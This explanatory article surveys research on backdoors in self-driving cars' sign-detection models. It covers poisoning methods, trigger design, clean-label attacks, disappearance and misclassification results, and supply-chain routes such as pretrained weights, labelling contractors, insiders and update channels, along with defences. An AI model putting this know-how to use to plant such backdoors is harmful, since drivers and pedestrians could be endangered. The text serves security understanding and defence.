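# Backdoors That Make Autonomous Vehicles Miss Stop Signs

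## What is a backdoor in a car's perception system?

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when a chosen condition, called the trigger, is present in the input. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems rely on trained models to find and read road signs, so a backdoor in one of those models could make a car miss the stop sign at one junction while reading every other stop sign correctly. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a concealed way around a system's normal checks.

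A backdoor in a sign-reading model matters because the rest of the car acts on the model's output.

### From the camera to the brakes

Traffic sign recognition is the part of a driving system that finds and reads road signs, usually from a camera behind the windscreen. It is common in ordinary cars as well as robotaxis. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports direct evidence of it in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

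An object detector processes each image from the car's camera, drawing a box around every object it finds and giving the box a class and a confidence score. For a stop sign, the output might be a box 40 pixels wide, the class "stop sign" and a score of 0.93. The software then discards every box that scores below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also discards more real signs that are faint or distant.

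Even a good detector misses signs in some frames, and it can miss far more when the sign is distant. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed an unaltered roadside stop sign from 45 metres down to 4 and ran the video through four detectors. YOLO v2, an older, fast design, found the sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 71% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31% between 15 and 20, and in none beyond 20. Faster R-CNN, a slower, two-stage design, found it in every frame at every distance.

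Single frames are unreliable, so the next stage, a tracker, links detections across frames. A typical tracker starts a track only after the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after the detector has missed the object for several frames in a row. The settings Wang, Luo and colleagues took from Baidu's Apollo driving software were 4 frames to start a track and 6 to delete it. Those from Autoware.AI, another driving system, were 3 and 5, and a tracker from the research literature waited 40 frames before deleting. At 30 miles per hour and 20 frames a second, a car moves about 0.7 metres between frames. So Apollo's tracker drops a sign after the car has travelled about 4 metres without detecting it, and the research tracker after about 27 metres.

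Some systems then combine the camera's result with data from other sensors. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on driving AI, treats this stage as optional. A stored map may also list a stop sign at the junction regardless of what the camera detects, and many commercial sign readers keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. The planner uses the resulting list of objects to plan a path and a speed. If the list contains a stop sign, the planned speed falls to zero at the stop line, and the controller applies the brakes to follow that plan.

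All of this has to happen while the car still has room to brake. Wang, Luo and colleagues put the braking distance at around 15 metres from 30 miles per hour and around 20 metres from 35. If the sign first enters the planner's list when the car is closer than that, the car can't stop at the line, even if the system detects the sign perfectly in every later frame.

### Other signals that mean stop

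Experiments usually use fixed octagonal stop signs, but a car also has to stop for other things, which make different demands on its perception pipeline. A traffic light stays in place but changes colour, so the dangerous failure is usually reading a red light as green rather than failing to detect the light. A map can tell the car where to look for the light, but not what colour it is.

An American school bus has a stop sign on a hinged arm, which swings out with flashing red lights while children get on or off. A road worker may hold a paddle with "STOP" on one side and "SLOW" on the other. These signs have no permanent position, so a map made in advance can't record them, and the car depends entirely on what its sensors detect in a few seconds. The car therefore has less backup when its detector misses one of these signs than when it misses a sign on a post.

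### Systems that merge the stages

In the modular pipeline above, engineers build detection, tracking, planning and control as separate components with defined outputs. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, describe a known weakness of this design, error propagation, in which later stages amplify noise from perception. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) adds that the modules have inconsistent objectives because engineers optimise each one separately.

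End-to-end systems replace most of the chain with one neural network that turns raw sensor data into a trajectory or into steering and braking commands. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems. Vision-language-action models extend this approach by basing the driving model on one that handles both images and text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, for example, takes video from several cameras and produces 64 points along the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds, with a written reason for the manoeuvre. NVIDIA intends developers to use this large model in the cloud to train smaller ones for the car. Hu and colleagues also describe dual-system designs, in which a vision-language model does the slower reasoning and a separate planner produces the path.

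In practice, some companies combine modular and end-to-end designs. Waymo began with many specialised models, including one just to tell when a light turned green, and moved towards fewer and larger ones. Its vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs individual objects, while a vision-language model handles rare and complicated scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to generate trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks them. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that NVIDIA also runs a conventional safety system in parallel with its end-to-end driving software.

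The evidence available to someone looking for a backdoor depends on the system's design. When a modular system misses a stop sign, the detector's output has no box where the sign stands. A fully end-to-end system may never produce boxes for signs, in which case the only evidence of a miss is a planned path in which the car doesn't slow down.

### The definition

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019), in *BadNets*, an early paper on the subject whose demonstrations included a stop sign with a sticker on it, gave the definition that most later work builds on. Take an input x, such as a camera image, and a function P that returns 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. An input with P(x) = 0 is a clean input. Compare the model the user actually received with the model that honest training would have produced:

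- where P(x) = 0, backdoored(x) = honest(x)
- where P(x) = 1, backdoored(x) ≠ honest(x)

The first line is an idealisation. Gu and colleagues require only that the backdoored model reach whatever accuracy the user demands on held-out test images. Two models with the same accuracy can misclassify different images. More theoretical work is stricter. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the tampered function must agree with the original on almost all inputs. Even the weaker condition is a problem for a car maker, because a backdoored model that meets it will pass an accuracy test on clean images.

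An object detector outputs a list of labeled boxes rather than a single label, so a backdoor can corrupt its output in several ways. In a disappearance attack, the detector reports no object where the sign stands. The attack only has to push the sign's confidence score below the detection threshold for the planner to receive no box for it. In a misclassification attack, the detector still draws the box but assigns the wrong class, such as a speed limit sign instead of a stop sign. *BadDet+* (2026) traces both kinds to the first study of backdoors in object detectors, which also covered detectors that report objects that are not there. A phantom stop sign is also a hazard because it can make a car brake unnecessarily.

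The definition puts almost no limits on P. The trigger can be a sticker on the sign or an ordinary object elsewhere in the scene. *BadDet+* cites work that used a basketball or a particular T-shirt, and *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial arrangement of several objects. In practice, though, the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US standards agency NIST. If a detector missed stop signs whenever the road was wet, its makers would notice the problem and fix it, even without suspecting an attack.

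*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a different definition, drawn from cryptography, in which a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains the model and also returns a secret key. The other uses the key to flip the model's answer by changing the input by no more than a small set amount. This definition is more precise about what the attacker holds and makes it possible to prove theorems about detection, but it fits roads less well. A basketball next to a sign is not obviously a small change to an image, and an arrangement of parked cars may need no change to the sign at all. The definition with P(x) covers both cases.

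P, the part of the model's computation that recognises the trigger, has to share the network's ordinary weights, the millions of numbers set by training, with everything else the network does. Gu and colleagues build intuition by describing a second small network that detects the trigger and overrides the main one. They note that this would not work in their setting, because the customer specifies the network's structure and would notice an extra part. An inspector therefore has no separate component to find, and usually does not have the honest model that the definition uses for comparison.

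Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. It is one way to create a backdoor, but an attacker with more access could instead alter the training code or set the weights directly. Poisoning can also do damage without a trigger, for instance by making a model worse at everything.

### Four ways to miss a sign

A backdoor is one of four possible explanations when a car's perception system fails to draw a bounding box around a stop sign. The explanations differ in who needed access to what, and when.

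| Cause | Access needed | When | The trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | None | – | Honest |
| Adversarial example | The sign or its surroundings, plus knowledge of this model or a similar one | Preparation in advance, alteration before the car arrives | Honest |
| Sensor attack | A position within range of the car's sensors, with suitable equipment | While the car is driving | Honest |
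| Backdoor | The training data, the training code or the weights, plus a trigger in the scene | Tampering before deployment, trigger while the car is driving | Tampered with |

Ordinary errors are the most familiar kind of failure. Low sun washes out the image, or a branch covers half the sign. YOLO v2's failure to detect signs beyond 20 metres is also an ordinary error. Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from their taxonomy because it involves no adversary.

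An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that was trained without tampering. The attacker searches for a pattern that the model gets wrong, so the search determines what the pattern looks like. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger first, and training then makes the model respond to it. Gu and colleagues say this freedom could make a trigger less noticeable than an adversarial sticker. An attacker can also make an adversarial example without access to the car maker's model. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks on commercial cars using patterns computed on publicly available models, which they expected to work on the cars' models too.

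Sensor attacks corrupt the image before any model processes it, so the attacker needs no contact with the model or its training data. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues studied electromagnetic interference with a camera's circuits, which leaves coloured strips across the picture. They simulated the strips on 10,000 road images and measured mean average precision, the standard score for a detector's accuracy over a whole test set. In clear weather, the most severe interference cut the score of one detection model, YOLOP, from 0.755 to 0.255, and two other models did about as badly. The paper also reviews earlier attacks that used lasers to change the apparent colour of a traffic light and ultrasound to blur the picture through the camera's stabiliser.

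Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. On a road, an attacker can need very little control over the data received in use. If the trigger is a common enough object, it may appear without anyone placing it, and the person who tampered with the training may be nowhere near the car.

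After an incident, glare and coloured strips are easier to rule out because they show up in the recorded images. A stop sign with something stuck to it is harder to diagnose, since the object could be an adversarial example or a backdoor trigger. Investigators can run the same images through a second model, trained independently on data from a trusted source. A backdoor trigger should have no effect on that model, so if it reads the sign correctly, a backdoor in the first model is more likely. This is weak evidence on its own, because adversarial patterns also often fail to carry over from one model to another, as Wang, Xie and colleagues found with commercial cars.

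*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that an attacker can put a backdoor into a classifier even when the training procedure is designed to resist adversarial examples.

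## How can a network learn to miss a stop sign only when a trigger is present?

A network picks up a backdoor in the same way that it learns to read signs. During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, training looks for the weights Θ that make this sum as small as possible:

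Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

Here x_i is a training image, z_i is its label, F_Θ(x_i) is the network's output and L is the loss on that one image. The sum does not depend on whether the labels are true. Suppose some stop signs in the training set have a yellow sticker and are labelled "speed limit". The sum is smallest when the network outputs "speed limit" for stop signs with the sticker and "stop" for the rest, so training adjusts the weights towards that behaviour.

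### The trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is a feature of the data like any other. They define a feature as any function that returns 1 for images containing some pattern and 0 for all others, so the P(x) in the definition of a backdoor is a feature, just as a test for cat's ears is. If g(k) is a model's average performance on images with a feature after training on k examples of it, the feature's strength is g(k+1) − g(k), the effect of one more example. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few more pictures improve the model's accuracy on that breed, whereas grass is a weak one. A useful trigger has to be strong because the attacker usually controls only a small part of the data.

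Some features work as triggers although nobody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could push a model trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, towards the label "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which antlers made a different model more likely to predict "deer". They conclude that no method can separate planted triggers from natural features without some assumption about the data or the attack.

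The same thing could happen with road signs. If annotators overlooked every stop sign with a certain kind of banner beside it, a detector might learn to ignore such signs, and the result would look just like a disappearance attack.

Networks often learn triggers early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss under nine attacks and found that in all of them it fell much faster on triggered examples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. A likely reason is that the trigger is easier to learn. A stop sign looks different depending on distance, angle and light, while a fixed sticker looks much the same each time and is always paired with the same label. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) links this to simplicity bias, networks' tendency to fit the simplest predictive features first. *BackdoorBench*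 (2024) adds that triggered examples all pull the weights towards one class, whereas clean examples pull them in many directions.

The pattern has exceptions. In some of *BackdoorBench*'s runs with the original BadNets attack, the loss fell more slowly on triggered examples than on clean ones, but the network still eventually learned the backdoor well. A defence that relies only on detecting unusually fast learning could miss these backdoors.

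The network may also learn to respond to more than the trigger the attacker chose. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) explains the mechanism using the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that its early layers compute from an image. Adding the trigger shifts that list into a region where the final layer gives the attacker's answer whatever else the image shows. Other changes to the image can cause a similar shift, so the network may respond to patterns that were never in its training data. Retraining the network to ignore one known trigger can therefore leave that region in place.

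### Why clean accuracy barely changes

On clean images, the part of the network that responds to the trigger stays mostly inactive. Gu and colleagues showed this first on handwritten digits, using a small bright pattern in a corner that was dark in every original image. A network trained without the backdoor misread 0.50% of clean digits, and the backdoored one misread 0.48%. With the pattern present, the backdoored network output the wrong digit the attacker had chosen more than 99% of the time. However, errors on clean digits rose with the share of tampered images in the training data.

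Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the effect exactly for a model small enough to solve by hand. It has one artificial neuron and sorts points into two classes:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f(x) decides the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is how far x lies along a direction u, squared and weighted by β. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class's training points by a trigger of strength α and relabels them as the other class.

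Without tampering, training sets β to zero because the squared term doesn't help separate the classes. Tampering makes β non-zero, in proportion to π, and the squared term then detects the trigger, because it is small for ordinary points and large for points that the trigger has pushed far along u. On clean points, the term mainly moves one class slightly away from the decision boundary and the other slightly towards it, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancel. The remaining change in clean accuracy is proportional to π², which is one in ten thousand when the tampered fraction is 1%.

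In the same model, the squared term helps the attacker. In simulations based on the statistics of a handwritten digit set, with 1% of one class tampered with, the trigger worked on 97% of points when the neuron could use the squared term and on 15% when it could not. If the tampered fraction is cut by a factor of 100, keeping the same success rate requires a trigger about three times as strong with the squared term, compared with ten times as strong without it.

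Seddik and Seddik warn that security audits based on linear models therefore overestimate how conspicuous a trigger needs to be. A model with one neuron and two classes is much simpler than a sign detector, but they found the same gap in a neural network trained on three sets of real images. The network needed a weaker trigger when it could learn its own features than when those features were frozen.

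### The BadNets stop sign experiment

Gu and colleagues first published their road sign experiment in 2017. They used Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and 8,612 images of US traffic signs, which they grouped into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They trained three backdoored networks to classify a stop sign as a speed limit when a trigger was on the sign. Each network had its own trigger, either a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks had the same structure as the one without a backdoor.

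| Share of signs (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warnings read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

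A buyer who checked only average accuracy would probably have accepted all three backdoored networks, and the one with the flower trigger even scored slightly better than the clean network, which had no backdoor. Checking each class separately would have revealed more. On speed limit signs, the bomb network's accuracy was 12 percentage points lower than the clean network's, which should have raised questions even if the buyer didn't suspect a backdoor. Accuracy on stop signs without a trigger, the class under attack, fell by less than two points with the yellow square and the bomb, and rose slightly with the flower.

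A sticker can also confuse a network without a backdoor by covering part of the sign. Gu and colleagues measured this in a second version of the attack, which was meant to make the backdoored network give any sign with the trigger a random wrong label. The yellow square lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy on triggered signs was 1.3%. Most of the attack's effect therefore came from the tampered training.

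The researchers had added the trigger to those images digitally. To test a physical trigger, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This showed that a physical object could set off a backdoor that the network had learned from edited images. But the test covered only one sign in still photographs, with no moving car and no tracker.

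They also looked for the backdoor inside the network. In the digit experiment, a few filters in the first layer specialised in recognising the trigger. They found no such filters in the sign networks, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles and the network has to build up its response to the trigger over several layers. But the random-label network had three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. These were in the last convolutional layer, the final stage of image processing before the network classifies each region. The other neurons in that layer behaved the same with and without the trigger. The three groups still responded to the trigger after the network was retrained on Swedish signs.

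An inspector's ordinary test images may therefore never activate the neurons involved in the backdoor. Gu and colleagues suggest examining the parts of a network that stay inactive during validation. They could compare the network's activity on clean and triggered images, which an inspector could not do.

### Many boxes for one sign

An image classifier gives one label per image, so a wrong label replaces the right one, but a detector can report several objects in the same place, so a wrong label may appear alongside the right one. BadNets measured which label a sign received, as if the network could give only one.

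A network can learn this because a detector proposes far more boxes than it reports. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one, while YOLO predicts boxes and classes across the whole image in one step. Both produce a large set of candidate boxes, many of which can cover the same sign. A filter called non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping the higher-scoring box when two overlap by more than a set amount.

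Many detectors apply this filter to each class separately. The documentation for PyTorch's *batched_nms*, a standard function, states that boxes in different categories do not suppress one another. A high-scoring "speed limit" box therefore can't remove a "stop" box in the same position.

Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.5 and proposes three boxes, A, B and C, that overlap heavily on one stop sign. The table gives the highest-scoring class for each box. All other classes score below 0.5.

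| Situation | Box A | Box B | Box C | What the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | stop 0.93 | stop 0.81 | stop 0.62 | One stop sign |
| Trigger, incomplete disappearance | stop 0.21 | stop 0.16 | stop 0.58 | One stop sign |
| Trigger, complete disappearance | stop 0.21 | stop 0.16 | stop 0.12 | Nothing |
| Trigger, incomplete misclassification | speed limit 0.95 | speed limit 0.86 | stop 0.62 | One speed limit and one stop sign |
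| Trigger, complete misclassification | speed limit 0.95 | speed limit 0.86 | speed limit 0.71 | One speed limit |

Without the trigger, all three boxes pass the threshold and the filter keeps only A. In the incomplete disappearance, the backdoor suppresses the two best boxes, but the planner still receives a stop sign because C scores 0.58. The sign is lost only if every box on it falls below 0.5 for "stop". In the incomplete misclassification, the filter removes B as a duplicate of A but keeps C because it belongs to another class, so the detector reports the sign twice.

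The detector's settings can change these outcomes. At a threshold of 0.6, the incomplete disappearance becomes a complete one. If the filter compared boxes across all classes, A would remove C in the incomplete misclassification, and the planner would receive only the speed limit. The same model could therefore pass a test in one configuration and lose the stop sign in another, so testers need to use the car's settings.

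Double reports also affect how to read published results. Attack success rate counts both misclassification rows as successes because the wrong label appears in both. The true detection rate, the share of triggered objects still reported under their correct class, distinguishes them. When *BadDet+* retested an earlier misclassification attack on three detectors, the wrong label appeared on more than 99% of triggered objects, but the detectors still reported the correct label for 45% to 76% of them.

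One of those three detectors was a transformer, a newer type of network. According to *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), transformer detectors such as DETR predict the final set of objects directly and don't need the overlap filter. Removing the filter evidently doesn't guarantee a single label per object.

A backdoored detector can have normal accuracy on clean images and still show traces of the backdoor in its candidate boxes, one step before the final output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues counted how often each class appeared among a detector's candidates on clean images. In models without a backdoor, the proportions stayed close to those in the training data, while in backdoored models they differed more. The attacks in this study affected every object in a scene, so a backdoor that affects only stop signs might leave a fainter trace.

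### Misclassification and disappearance

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) defined four goals an attacker of an object detector might have. They tested an attack for each goal on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using two public collections of everyday photographs. The class the attacker cared about was usually "person".

| Goal | Effect of the trigger | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
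| Object generation | The detector reports an object that is not there | 95.4–98.3 |
| Regional misclassification | The detector gives a nearby object the attacker's label | 59.4–88.2 |
| Global misclassification | One trigger changes the label of every object in the image | 47.4–75.7 |
| Object disappearance | The detector stops reporting a nearby object | 55.3–80.0 |

Generation was the easiest goal, probably because the network only has to recognise the trigger. To make an object disappear, the trigger has to outweigh everything in the image that identifies the object. Chan and colleagues found that the boxes of vanished objects had an average confidence of more than 0.75 without the trigger and below 0.22 with it, well under the threshold of 0.5. The same trigger made fewer than 5% of objects vanish from models without the backdoor, so it was not simply hiding them from view.

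Disappearance was less reliable when Chan and colleagues chose a class with fewer examples. The success rate was 37.2% when they targeted "sheep" instead of "person". They attribute the lower rate to the small number of sheep in the data, but they also tampered with a smaller share of the images in that test (1% instead of 20%).

Misclassification and disappearance, the two goals that matter most for stop signs, affect the car differently. Under the definition in *ODPure* (2026), a misclassification leaves the bounding box in the right place, so the planner still receives a sign at the junction, but with the wrong instruction. If that instruction is a speed limit, the car could even keep moving. After a disappearance, the planner receives no sign at all. A map that lists the stop sign would disagree with the detector in either case, but a check only for whether the camera found some sign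 would catch just the disappearance.

*BadDet+* points out that detectors treat a region with no object as background, either through an explicit background class or by giving every real class a low score. A disappearance attack is therefore a misclassification attack in which the attacker's chosen label is "background". Both this and an ordinary misclassification attack require the network to suppress the correct class in every box that covers the sign, but the ordinary attack must also make the network confidently predict a wrong class.

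An attacker can train a detector to miss any object that has the trigger on it, whatever the object's class. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) tested this on three detectors, and its examples include a stop sign. On clean images, the backdoored models' mean average precision was at most one point below that of models trained without the backdoor. On triggered images, the backdoored models scored between 7.7% and 13.5%, while the others scored between 35.2% and 39.2%.

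Those low scores overstate how many objects vanished. Mean average precision also falls when a detector reports an object twice or draws its box in the wrong place, and *BadDet+* found both errors in this attack. The useful measure for stop signs is the share of signs for which the detector reports no stop sign at all.

### Poisoned data with correct labels

All the sign and detector attacks above used training data with some wrong annotations. Either a stop sign was labeled "speed limit" or a visible object had no usable box. A careful reviewer could in principle find these errors, but researchers disagree about how likely that is. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, consider a mismatch between the objects in an image and those in its annotation file easy to spot. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* argues that annotators miss objects so often, especially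 in crowded scenes, that a few more missing boxes would not attract attention. Both could be right, depending on how consistently a company's annotators work. A missing box around a large, unobstructed stop sign should stand out more than one around a distant pedestrian in a crowd.

Clean-label attacks avoid the problem by changing only the images, so every label looks correct to a human reviewer. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) traces the idea to a 2019 study of image classifiers and reports that such attacks generally need more tampered images and succeed less often than attacks that also change labels. In an illustration from Khaddaj and colleagues, a model trained on correctly labelled images, including some of cats wearing hats, became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else.

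Cheng and colleagues showed that the approach also works on object detectors. They tested four models on COCO, one of the photograph collections used for *BadDet*, and counted only objects that each model had detected correctly before the trigger was added.

| Detector | Triggered objects that disappeared (%) | Same test on an honest model (%) | Clean mAP, honest → backdoored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
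| YOLOv3 | 93.5 | 6.6 | 44.3 → 43.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 85.9 | 2.5 | 53.9 → 53.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.0 | 2.5 | 40.3 → 40.1 |
| DETR | 50.7 | 1.6 | 39.9 → 39.1 |

To get these figures, Cheng and colleagues altered 10% of the training images for the two YOLO models and every image for Faster R-CNN and DETR. Someone who supplies the whole dataset could alter every image, but an outsider who slips some pictures into a large dataset could not. In separate tests, the success rate was 92.6% with 5% of the images altered and 43.9% with 1%. A backdoored model trained on COCO also missed 97.5% of objects with digitally added triggers in BDD100K, a collection of images taken from cars.

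*Mirage* (2026) extends clean-label attacks beyond cameras to detectors that use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and notes that the poisoned data passes checks for consistent labels. A company that reviews only the annotations of the data it buys would miss the tampering, so it also has to examine the images or lidar scans themselves and know where they came from.

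## How could a backdoored model reach a vehicle, and has it happened?

A carmaker rarely builds a sign-reading model entirely from its own data, code and computers. It may buy images, pay another company to label them, start from a model that someone else trained, and rent computers to finish the training. Each of these gives outsiders a chance to change the model, and some of the carmaker's own staff have even more access.

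### Data and labels

Someone who supplies a whole dataset can alter both the images and the labels. An outsider who slips images into a public dataset has a harder job because they control only a small share of it.

Carmakers are less exposed to this than many companies because they can record images with their own vehicles. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that companies with more mature AI projects tended to take less of their training data from public sources, though the correlation was weak. An outsider could still place an object where a carmaker's recording cars would film it, but they would have to do so often enough to affect training, and they would not control the labels.

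The usual safeguard against poisoned training images is a provenance record, which lists where each image came from, who supplied it and what has happened to it since. The record should include a hash of each image file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. It can't show whether an image was already poisoned when it arrived, but if a supplier later turns out to be compromised, engineers can find everything it delivered and retrain the model without it.

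A labelling contractor normally controls the labels but not the images, so it can't add a sticker to a stop sign. But it could deliberately mislabel signs that already appear beside a particular object. This attack is plausible when a carmaker outsources large labelling jobs, although a single annotator may see too few of the relevant images to have much effect. A manager with access to the whole annotation database could do more.

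Carmakers can have an independent team relabel a random sample. If one stop sign label in 1,000 is false, a check of 1,000 randomly chosen stop signs has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one false label, and a check of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. One false label looks like an ordinary mistake, so reviewers also need to check whether the errors have something in common, such as the same object in the background or the same annotator.

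### Pretrained weights

Developers often start from pretrained weights, which another organisation has trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune them by continuing the training on their own data. An attacker who produces the pretrained weights controls the data, the code and the weights themselves, and so can plant a backdoor without access to the carmaker's systems. Fine-tuning third-party models is common. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents did so, and only 24.3% used no third-party models.

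Gu and colleagues looked at how people obtained pretrained models from the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, which hosted 39 models. Anyone could edit its wiki page and point a link to a different file. The weights were usually stored on outside servers, which an attacker could break into. Listings could include a hash so that users could check their download, but 22 had none. One well-known model didn't match its published hash, probably because its author had updated the file and forgotten to change the hash. None of the model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch.

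Gu and colleagues recommend that users get models from trusted sources over secure connections and that repositories require digital signatures. A signature proves that a file came from a particular publisher and hasn't changed since it was signed. This protects against someone swapping the file on a server, but not against a publisher signing a model that already has a backdoor.

### What survives retraining

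A carmaker that fine-tunes a pretrained model might expect to overwrite any backdoor in it. Gu and colleagues tested this by adapting one of their backdoored US sign networks to Swedish signs, using only clean images. They used a common method, retraining the three final layers, which do the classification, from scratch and leaving the earlier image-processing layers unchanged. For comparison, they adapted a US network without a backdoor in the same way.

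| Swedish network built from | Clean signs read correctly (%) | Triggered signs read correctly (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| US network with a strengthened backdoor | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |

The backdoor survived retraining, but in a much weaker form. The original US network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, while the retrained Swedish network classified 61.6% correctly. The trigger still caused the Swedish network to make more mistakes, but the attacker could no longer control which ones. The effect was clearest on mandatory signs, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 22.3 percentage points in the backdoored network and 4.8 in the clean one. On warning signs, much of the damage came from the sticker itself, which lowered even the clean network's accuracy by 17.3 points.

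Gu and colleagues could make more of the backdoor survive by strengthening it in the US network before passing the network on, but this lowered accuracy on clean signs. Accuracy was 4.4 points below that of the network without the backdoor in the version shown in the table, and 13.3 points below in the strongest version. A buyer with a good independent baseline would have a reason to reject the strongest version.

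A carmaker with plenty of road images would probably retrain the earlier layers too, and this experiment doesn't show how much of the backdoor would survive. Fine-tuning to remove a backdoor is a separate technique with its own evidence.

### Training, insiders and updates

A company that outsources training sends out a description of the network and gets back finished weights, and the trainer controls every step in between. Large self-driving companies have little reason to outsource all of their training. But a carmaker that buys a complete camera system is in a similar position to a company that does, because it receives a trained model and has to judge it mostly by testing.

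A carmaker that rents cloud computers gives up less control, because it runs its own code on its own data. To plant a backdoor, the provider or someone who had broken into its machines would have to tamper with a running job or a stored file. An attacker could also target the training code. Grosse and colleagues found that 88.8% of their survey respondents used open-source code. They cite attacks in which a tampered library changes the order of the training data or the model's starting weights, but they consider these attacks complex because the attacker must first get the library onto the victim's machine.

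Reproducible training is the most direct control at this stage. The carmaker records the data, code, settings and random numbers used to train a model, then repeats the training on separate machines and compares the weights. A large difference could mean that someone changed the weights or interfered with the first run. Exact matches take some effort because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences can grow during training. Repeating the run also doubles the computation. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that came from the recorded data, because the second run will reproduce it.

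An insider may not need any of these outside routes. An engineer who prepares the data, trains the model and approves the release could plant a backdoor at any step and then sign off on the result. Separation of duties divides those jobs among people who check one another's changes, so an attacker would need an accomplice or a careless reviewer. This is standard practice for financial systems and important software, and is probably the cheapest of the controls here. It works less well if reviewers approve thousands of new images without looking at them.

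The last way in is the software update channel, which manufacturers use to send new models to cars already on the road. An attacker who could send their own updates could replace the whole model without poisoning anything. Cars can reject any update that lacks the manufacturer's signature, which makes the signing key and the people who can use it the main targets. The signature doesn't help if the model was backdoored before the manufacturer signed it, because the update system would then deliver the backdoor to the whole fleet.

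### A backdoor in one subnetwork

Testing becomes harder when a car doesn't always run the same network. A SuperNet is a large network from which the software can select smaller ones, called subnetworks, that share its weights. A car might use a slow, accurate subnetwork at low speed in a storm and a faster one in clear weather. According to *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025), a SuperNet can contain up to 10^19 subnetworks and often takes more than a thousand hours of processor time to train. Organisations therefore share pretrained SuperNets, which gives an attacker a way to introduce a backdoor. The paper also lists insiders and malware on training servers as possible routes.

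Subnetworks in a SuperNet share weights, so a backdoor normally spreads to many of them. When Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned a SuperNet in the conventional way, the trigger worked in almost every subnetwork they sampled, so a tester could have found the backdoor in almost any of them. Their new method concentrates the backdoor in one chosen subnetwork and others similar to it. They tried it on two SuperNets trained to recognise traffic signs, choosing six target subnetworks in each. The attack success rate in the targets was between 75.0% and 99.3% for one SuperNet and between 94.7% and 99.6% for the other. In the comparison subnetworks, it was below 7% in all but one case, where it was 17.0%.

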